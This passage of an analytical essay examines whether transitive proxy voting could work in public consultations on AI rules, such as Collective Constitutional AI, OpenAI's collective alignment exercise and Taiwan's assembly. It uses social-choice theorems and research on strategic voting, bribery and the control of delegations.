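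Logical links cause the same difficulty even if each statement has a fixed value to a participant. Suppose the organiser avoids the original contradiction by putting only *p* and *q* to a vote and deriving *r* from the results. To Bruno, *p* is worth 1, *q* −1 and *r* −3. If he votes sincerely, all three pass, for a total of −3. If he votes no to *p*, only *q* passes, for a total of −1. Massó and Barberà, in *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, characterise the strategy-proof rules for cases like this, in which some combinations of statements are impossible.

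### Does delegating statement by statement preserve honesty?

The result for a single statement also holds for several statements if preferences are separable and the statements are independent. Each statement then has its own delegation graph and its own majority vote between yes and no. We saw in Freya's example that participants in such a vote can never do better than to vote directly for the side they favour. We can therefore correct an insincere ballot or a tactical choice of delegates one statement at a time, as we did for Selma. As before, each participant must know which side they favour, and nobody else's delegations may depend on what that participant submits.

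If the statements are linked and the organiser repairs inconsistent ballots, one person's vote on one statement can change how another person's vote on a different statement is counted. Suppose Fritz, who rejects all three statements, joins Amir, Bruno, Chloe and Daria. Daria delegates as before and cares most about *r*, then *p*, then *q*, and the organiser repairs her ballot with Colley and Grandi's method.

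| Amir's ballot on *p*, *q*, *r* | Daria's repaired ballot | Votes for *p*, *q*, *r* out of five | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes (sincere) | yes, no, no | 3, 2, 1 | *p* |
| no, yes, no | no, yes, no | 1, 3, 0 | *q* |

If *q* matters more to Amir than *p*, he gains by voting against *p* even though he supports it. His insincere vote removes the contradiction from Daria's ballot, so the repair leaves her vote for *q* unchanged.

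Giving each participant a single proxy makes most of these repairs unnecessary, but combining it with the agreement rule again gives participants a reason to misstate their views to attract delegations. Suppose *p* and *q* are the only statements on the ballot. Priya favours both, and *p* matters more to her. Tariq rejects both. Three other people oppose *q* and are undecided on *p*, and all three trust Priya most and Tariq second. If Priya states her views sincerely, the agreement rule requires the three to name Tariq, and both statements fail by four votes to one. If she pretends to oppose *q*, they name her, and *p* passes by four votes to one.

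If voters could choose a separate delegate for each statement, the three could vote no on *q* themselves and still give Priya their votes on *p*. She would then get the same result without lying.

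## How consultations on AI rules compare with the assumptions

In the examples so far, a fixed group of people voted on a fixed list of options, the organiser counted the votes by a published rule, and everyone accepted the winner. Consultations on AI rules usually meet these conditions less strictly. There also seems to be no published case of one that let participants pass a vote from delegate to delegate, so transitive proxy voting in this setting is still a design question. To judge how it might work, we need to know what organisers have asked people to do and how the answers were used.

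### What organisers have done

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to help write a chatbot's constitution, a list of principles that guides its training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 people took part. They reflected the adult population by age, gender, income and region, although screening questions removed people who showed no familiarity with generative AI. On Polis, an online platform for large-group discussion, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how the AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275.

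The organisers used software to sort the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did, rather than taking a simple majority vote. They accepted statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had already written. The cut-off score was about 0.723.

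Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own. The first showed less social bias, and the two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. Anthropic was not obliged to use the public version in its products. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, its own staff led the writing, with feedback from colleagues and external reviewers (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026, *Claude's Constitution*).

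OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation that collected rankings instead of votes. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each one and explained their choices. OpenAI did not ask them to read its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It had a model rank the same responses by applying the Spec, and this ranking agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Where the two differed, researchers or a model drafted changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of these, deferred others and set the rest aside, and the company did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in public feedback of this kind.

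Taiwan's government held an assembly in 2024 on fraudulent online advertisements made with generative AI. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, says the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people who statistically matched the wider population. They met online in 44 groups of about ten. A proposal went forward only if everyone in the group could accept it, and the AI system in each virtual room only summarised, kept time and encouraged quiet people to speak. The assembly could propose measures, but any legal duty on advertising platforms would need legislation.

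Some companies have also consulted the public jointly. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, September 2025) described plans for a Stanford forum on AI agents with six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Stanford had already run two forums with Meta, in which 1,500 people from six countries read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. The new forum was to give the companies "direct insight into what users want", so its role was again advisory.

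### Proposals that come close to delegation

The political economist Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the study of blockchain organisations, has linked delegated voting to AI oversight. In a talk for the Hoover Institution, also called *Liquid Democracy*, Hall (2025) describes Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as experimenting with delegating decisions to randomly sampled citizens. This differs from proxy voting because the company picks the panel by sampling, and nobody outside the panel has given a member their vote or can take it back.

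*Votiverse* (Macrini, 2026) describes a more direct model, a general-purpose platform. Macrini did not design it for AI rules, but it offers most of what an organiser would need. Participants can delegate on everything, on one topic or on a single question, and the narrowest delegation applies. A direct vote always overrides a delegation, and people can withdraw a delegation until voting closes. If nobody in a delegation loop votes, the platform counts everyone in the loop as abstaining.

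Votiverse lets people delegate a vote, because someone else can exercise judgement for them, but not a survey response, because its purpose is to record their own experience. This distinction would rule out delegation in some AI consultations. If OpenAI wants to know how people in Kenya or Chile react to a chatbot's answer, a participant who copies someone else's ranking adds no information. But participants might reasonably defer to somebody who knows more if the question is whether a model should give medical advice at all.

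Macrini also lists a guarantee that voting directly never leaves a participant worse off. This holds for a yes-or-no question with one delegate each, as Freya's example showed, but it can fail when someone votes sincerely on three options. When Greta, Nils and Olga voted, Olga's sincere ballot led to her worst result, whereas delegating to Nils would have made C win.

Other proposals would let software act as the delegate. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 451* quotes Hall's idea of a "tireless, automated delegate" for each citizen, which could follow politics and suggest how to vote. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) considers agents that receive votes under transitive delegation and warns that one capable agent could collect them from many users. Hall notes that a few private companies would own the underlying systems. In a consultation on AI rules, a company's model might therefore cast thousands of votes on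 how to regulate that company. Counting each vote equally would not prevent this.

*Toward Web 4.0* also reviews evidence on whether delegation leads to better decisions. In experiments by Campbell and colleagues, people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the groups did worse than they would have under a majority vote in which everyone took part. Berinsky and colleagues, by contrast, find that delegation is unlikely to do much harm if people tend to choose better-informed delegates. An organiser should probably not assume that delegation will improve the answers.

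Most recent proposals for giving the public more power over AI favour deliberation instead. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and governments, and the Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies to feed into international talks. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) objects that liquid democracy settles who decides but not how they deliberate. That description is fair, but an organiser could combine delegation with deliberation by holding discussions first and letting people who missed them delegate to someone who attended.

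### Checking the assumptions

| Assumption | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's exercise | Taiwan's assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | Agree or disagree, with a pass | Four responses to rank | Open proposals |
| Fixed electorate | Fixed sample, but each person saw only some statements | Fixed sample, but each person saw only some prompts | Fixed sample, split into tables |
| Fixed agenda | No, participants added statements | Yes, OpenAI chose the prompts | No, participants proposed measures |
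| Mechanical count | In part | No | No |
| Binding result | No | No | No |

Collective Constitutional AI comes closest to May's setting, because it asked participants to agree or disagree with each statement. But a pass counts the same as a disagreement, since only agreement raises a statement's score. Changing a vote from "disagree" to "pass" therefore doesn't improve a statement's chances, whereas positive responsiveness requires such a change to break a tie.

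The score also violates ballot-swap anonymity on a single statement. Suppose one opinion group has 70 members, of whom 61 agree, and the other has 30, of whom 25 agree. The score is 61/70 × 25/30, or about 0.726, and the statement passes. Now suppose someone in the larger group who disagreed swaps answers with someone in the smaller group who agreed, while the groups stay the same. The total is still 86 in favour, but the score falls to 62/70 × 24/30, or about 0.709, and the statement fails. Agreement counts for more in the smaller group, which the organisers wanted because it stops a large group from overruling a small one.

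If a statement's score is the product of each group's rate of agreement, delegation could let one person veto almost any statement. Suppose the groups have 700 and 300 members, and 95 per cent of the first and 90 per cent of the second agree with a statement, for a score of 0.855. If 100 members of the smaller group had instead voted through one delegate who disagreed, that delegate would hold a tenth of all votes. Agreement in the group would fall to 60 per cent and the score to 0.57, so the statement would fail although 84.5 per cent of all votes supported it. Participants who delegate every statement to the same person would also have identical ballots, which might lead the software to treat them as a separate opinion group.

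Harding's theorem assumes a fixed electorate, with an odd number of participants whose votes all arrive. In Collective Constitutional AI, 1,002 people voted on hundreds of statements, but each person voted on fewer than 40 on average. Delegation could help, because a participant who had voted on 40 statements could delegate their votes on the rest to someone with more time. But the delegates would have to vote on nearly all of those statements, or the votes would be lost.

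Delegation can also make a representative sample less representative. Suppose an organiser chooses 447 people so that their views resemble those of the population. If 200 of them delegate to a handful of confident speakers, every vote still counts once, but the people choosing how to vote are no longer a representative group. Opening the vote to the public would avoid this problem, but somebody would then have to check that each participant is a different person. Macrini warns about fake participants, and Li and Pournaras attach ballots and delegations only to pseudonyms such as blockchain addresses. Renaming anonymity gives no protection against fake participants, since it requires the rule to treat every name alike.

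May's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem both assume a fixed list of options, regardless of who drew it up. In Collective Constitutional AI, the organisers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, and the Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which of the public's statements to remove. One of the removed statements would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that companies may exclude contentious matters, deliberately or not, and so limit the public to choices that hardly affect the companies' business. Counting votes fairly among the remaining options would not correct that.

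An agenda that grows during the vote also affects delegation, because someone who delegates on Monday may be handing over their vote on a statement written on Thursday. This may be acceptable if the delegation covers a clear topic and the participant hears about new statements in time to vote on them directly.

*Mechanical count.* Even in Collective Constitutional AI, the calculation did not settle everything, because the organisers removed duplicates and merged similar statements. Three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became one principle, and a participant who had agreed with only one of them could not vote on the combination. The organisers also filled a limited number of places with the highest-scoring statements, so whether one statement passed depended on the scores of the others. A participant who knew this could have helped a favourite statement by disagreeing with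 its rivals. The earlier result that honest voting is best when each statement is decided separately therefore does not apply.

Taiwan's tables did not count votes. Under a rule that lets any one person block a proposal, a delegate with five votes has no more power to block than a delegate with one. Delegation would still make proposals more likely to pass, because fewer people could object. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal put to ten people passes about 35 per cent of the time. If four of the ten have delegated to others at the table, it passes about 53 per cent of the time.

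### When the organiser interprets the answers

None of these consultations bound its organiser. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech in which Claudia Chwalisz criticised AI companies for this and asked whether such exercises amount to oversight or only to a search for legitimacy. Advisory status also changes what the theorems can establish, because the voting rule *f* produces only a recommendation. The organiser then decides based on that recommendation and other considerations, such as safety policy or cost.

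May's conditions can hold for the participants' recommendation even if they fail for the company's decision. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a change to a principle that ranks higher in its hierarchy of instructions. That may be sensible, but it means a proposal to change a high-ranking principle needs more support than a proposal to keep it, so the procedure is not neutral. Positive responsiveness also fails if the company has already ruled out a change on safety grounds, because no amount of added support will then make it win. Majority rule remains the only fair way, in May's sense, to work out what the participants recommend.

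Gibbard's general version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any procedure in which people's actions together determine the result, so we can include the organiser of a consultation as a participant. An organiser who may choose any option after reading the answers is a dictator in the theorem's sense. The theorem makes an exception for dictatorships, so it no longer implies that somebody has a reason to vote insincerely.

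In practice, the organiser of a consultation usually intends to respond to what participants say. If participants can predict the response, the organiser's habits amount to a voting rule, and the theorem applies to that rule, whatever counting method the organiser has announced.

Suppose 100 people choose among refusing (R), answering with cautions (C) and answering in full (F). Of these, 59 put C first, 20 put R first, and 21 rank F, C, R. The organiser has said it will count first choices. C has a clear majority, and nobody can gain by voting differently. But suppose the organiser's staff will change the current policy, R, only if some option has at least 60 first choices.

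| Votes | R | C | F | Staff's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 20 | 59 | 21 | Keep R |
| One supporter of F puts C first | 20 | 60 | 20 | Adopt C |

A supporter of F who has heard about the threshold now gains by voting insincerely. In a yes-or-no vote, such a threshold gives nobody a reason to vote insincerely, although it breaks neutrality.

Delegation gives an organiser who interprets the results more information to weigh. If staff learn that six people cast all 59 votes for C, they may well give those votes less weight. The result would then depend on the route the votes took, which Harding's theorem excludes, and participants would not know in advance how much less those votes would count. An organiser could prevent this by giving decision-makers only the totals, but the decision-makers would have good reason to ask how many people had considered the question.

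Written explanations are harder still to combine with delegation. OpenAI tested some proposed changes by having a model judge whether participants' explanations supported them. A delegate with 100 votes would write one explanation. The organiser could count it once, which would ignore the delegators, or 100 times, although the 99 delegators may have delegated for other reasons. Direct participation seems better for an exercise that mainly collects reasons.

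Making the result binding would restore the link between the count and the decision. A company could promise to follow the result if enough people voted, as Facebook did in 2009. But a turnout requirement can cause a vote against a proposal to help it pass, even in an ordinary yes-or-no vote. Suppose a proposal becomes binding only if at least 30 people vote and a majority support it. If 29 people vote yes and nobody votes no, the proposal fails. If an opponent then votes no, turnout reaches 30 and the proposal passes by 29 votes to one. The opponent would have done better to abstain, so a direct vote is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as any other choice. Votiverse allows groups to set a turnout requirement, and an organiser who uses one should decide whether delegated votes count towards it. If they do, an opponent who carries five other people's votes could cause the proposal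 to pass when turnout would otherwise be only 24.

A legal duty to follow a public vote might also face constitutional objections in the United States. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of documents that encode a model's values raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment. A voluntary commitment by a company would avoid those problems, but the company could withdraw it.

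### Changing who delegates to whom

An organiser may alter the voting procedure, or an outsider may tamper with it. Voting theorists call both of these control. Neither May's theorem nor the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers control, and delegation creates new opportunities for it.

An organiser can decide the result without falsifying anything, by choosing whether to classify a question as health or child safety. Suppose nine people vote on whether a model may discuss drug doses with anyone who claims to be an adult. A pharmacist and one other person vote yes, while a child-safety campaigner and one other person vote no. The other five have delegated health questions to the pharmacist and child-safety questions to the campaigner.

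| Topic chosen by the organiser | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 7 | 2 |
| Child safety | 2 | 7 |

Both labels are defensible, and the organiser's choice between them decides the result. In Votiverse, administrators define the questions and can cancel one that has the wrong topic. Macrini notes that these administrators are typically volunteers from the group, not neutral outsiders. An organiser could reduce the risk of swaying the result by fixing the topic of every question before anyone delegates, or by asking participants to confirm their delegate for each question.

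The organiser has the same power when participants name several acceptable delegates without ranking them. If Ruth votes yes, Sam votes no, and Tess would accept either as her delegate, the organiser can make either side win by choosing Tess's delegate. Supporters of the losing side could fairly complain that the software had decided the vote. *Who won?* (Bentert, Boehmer and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is easy to check whether an option wins whichever acceptable delegates the organiser picks. For a yes-or-no question, the organiser counts the participants whose votes would go to yes under any choice of delegates, and yes is certain to win if they make up more than half.

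Checking whether an option could win under at least one choice is also easy with two options. With three options and a count of first choices, the check is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. An option can then win without a majority, but only if the other votes split evenly enough between its rivals. Finding such a split may require trying very many combinations.

An outsider might change the delegations themselves, by persuasion, payment or a break-in. *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues, 2024) gives each arrow in the delegation graph a cost and examines whether someone with a fixed budget can redirect enough arrows to make a chosen option the sole winner. In the panel of nine, Ada had named Ben, and Ben had named Dana, whose four votes gave R its win over F and C. Redirecting Ben's delegation away from Dana would have moved Ada's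 vote as well as his own.

| Ben's delegate | R | C | F | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana (original) | 4 | 2 | 3 | R |
| Ines | 2 | 2 | 5 | F |
| Gita | 2 | 4 | 3 | C |

By redirecting Ben alone, an outsider could make either of the losing options win, because Ada's vote follows his.

Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues prove that the outsider's problem is easy to solve when each participant has one delegate and each casting voter supports one option. Their method starts with the people nobody has delegated to and works towards the casting voter. For each person, it records the lowest cost of capturing one vote, two votes and so on from that person's branch. If every redirection costs the same, redirecting Ada or Emil captures one vote from Dana, redirecting Ben captures two, and redirecting both Ben and Emil captures three. The method combines these lists to find the cheapest way to put the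 chosen option ahead of every other.

The problem becomes NP-hard if casting voters may approve several options, or if participants may have several delegates whose ballots the organiser combines. In both cases a single redirection can affect several options or several people's ballots in ways that are hard to add up. The outsider may also aim to change one person's power instead of the winner. *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) examines that problem in a model where a central organiser chooses the casting voters.

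### Bribery before and after people delegate

Bentert and colleagues distinguish bribery before the organiser settles the delegations from bribery afterwards. Beforehand, the briber can add or remove a limited number of acceptable delegates or direct votes. They prove that finding the best changes is NP-hard even with two options, no loops and at most two choices per person. The problem is hard because votes can take alternative routes, so removing one choice may guarantee several votes only in combination with other removals.

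The problem is much easier when everyone has a single delegate. For a majority vote, the briber pays the casting voters on the other side in order of voting weight, starting with the largest. Paying a delegator is never better, because a casting voter carries at least as many votes as anyone whose delegation chain leads to them.

Suppose 1,001 people take part in a consultation, about as many as in the exercises by Anthropic and OpenAI, and all intend to oppose a new rule. Ten casting voters carry 60 votes each, and the other 401 people vote only for themselves. To pass the rule, a briber would need to win over only nine casting voters, who carry 540 votes between them, instead of the 501 people needed without delegation. Casting voters who know their own importance may ask for larger bribes, but nine secret payments are easier to arrange than 501.

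With three options, the heaviest casting voter is not always the best one to bribe. Suppose one person with six votes supports C, another with five votes supports F, and three people with four votes each support R. R leads with 12. If a briber who wants C pays the supporter of F, C rises to 11 and still loses. If the briber pays one supporter of R instead, C rises to ten, R falls to eight, and C wins. Bentert and colleagues give a method that quickly finds the cheapest bribes in this case too. The method tries every possible winning total. For each one, the briber pays supporters of any rival above that total until the rival falls to it, then buys any further votes the chosen option needs.

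The right to vote directly gives delegators some protection if they discover the bribe before voting closes. Sealing all submissions until the count, as Li and Pournaras propose, would also make it harder for a briber to find out who carries the most votes. But a well-known delegate often has an obvious following, and an organiser who runs the software may know how many votes each delegate carries.

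### Why hard problems give a small panel little protection

Some of these problems are NP-hard, which Bentert and colleagues describe as a possible barrier against manipulation, though only against the best manipulation in the worst case. There are several reasons not to rely on this barrier in a consultation.

The simplest is size. NP-hardness concerns how fast the work can grow as the number of participants rises, and a small case may take very little time. The panel of nine has four delegators, each of whom could name any of eight other people, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, or 4,096, possible sets of delegations. A laptop could check them all almost instantly, whatever the voting rule. Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues use the same idea to prove that checking every possibility works when there are few voters.

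A larger panel is still vulnerable to someone who plans only a few changes. Suppose 50 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each may list several acceptable delegates. A briber could add or remove any of 50 × 49 possible delegations and 50 × 2 possible direct votes, or 2,550 in all. There are about 3.2 million ways to choose two of them, which a computer can also check. Bentert and colleagues point out that most versions of their bribery problem become manageable in this way when the number of changes is small.

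The hard cases may also be rare. Researchers prove hardness by building special delegation graphs that encode a difficult puzzle, such as choosing the fewest points in a network that touch every line. Real delegation graphs may look very different, and these proofs do not show that a typical one is hard. A briber also does not need the cheapest solution. For a restricted version of the problem with several approved options, Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues give a method that comes as close to the lowest cost as the user wants and is fast when there are few casting voters.

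In the simplest consultation, where participants vote yes or no and name one delegate each, redirecting delegations and bribing casting voters are easy to plan. An organiser therefore has to rely on ordinary precautions, such as letting participants check where their vote has gone and recording every change to a delegation.

An honest organiser can also use these calculations. Bentert and colleagues suggest measuring a result's security by the smallest number of changes that would reverse it. The organiser could calculate this number before announcing the winner and check the records more carefully if it is low. For the panel of nine, the number is one, because redirecting Emil from Dana to Kim would make F win.
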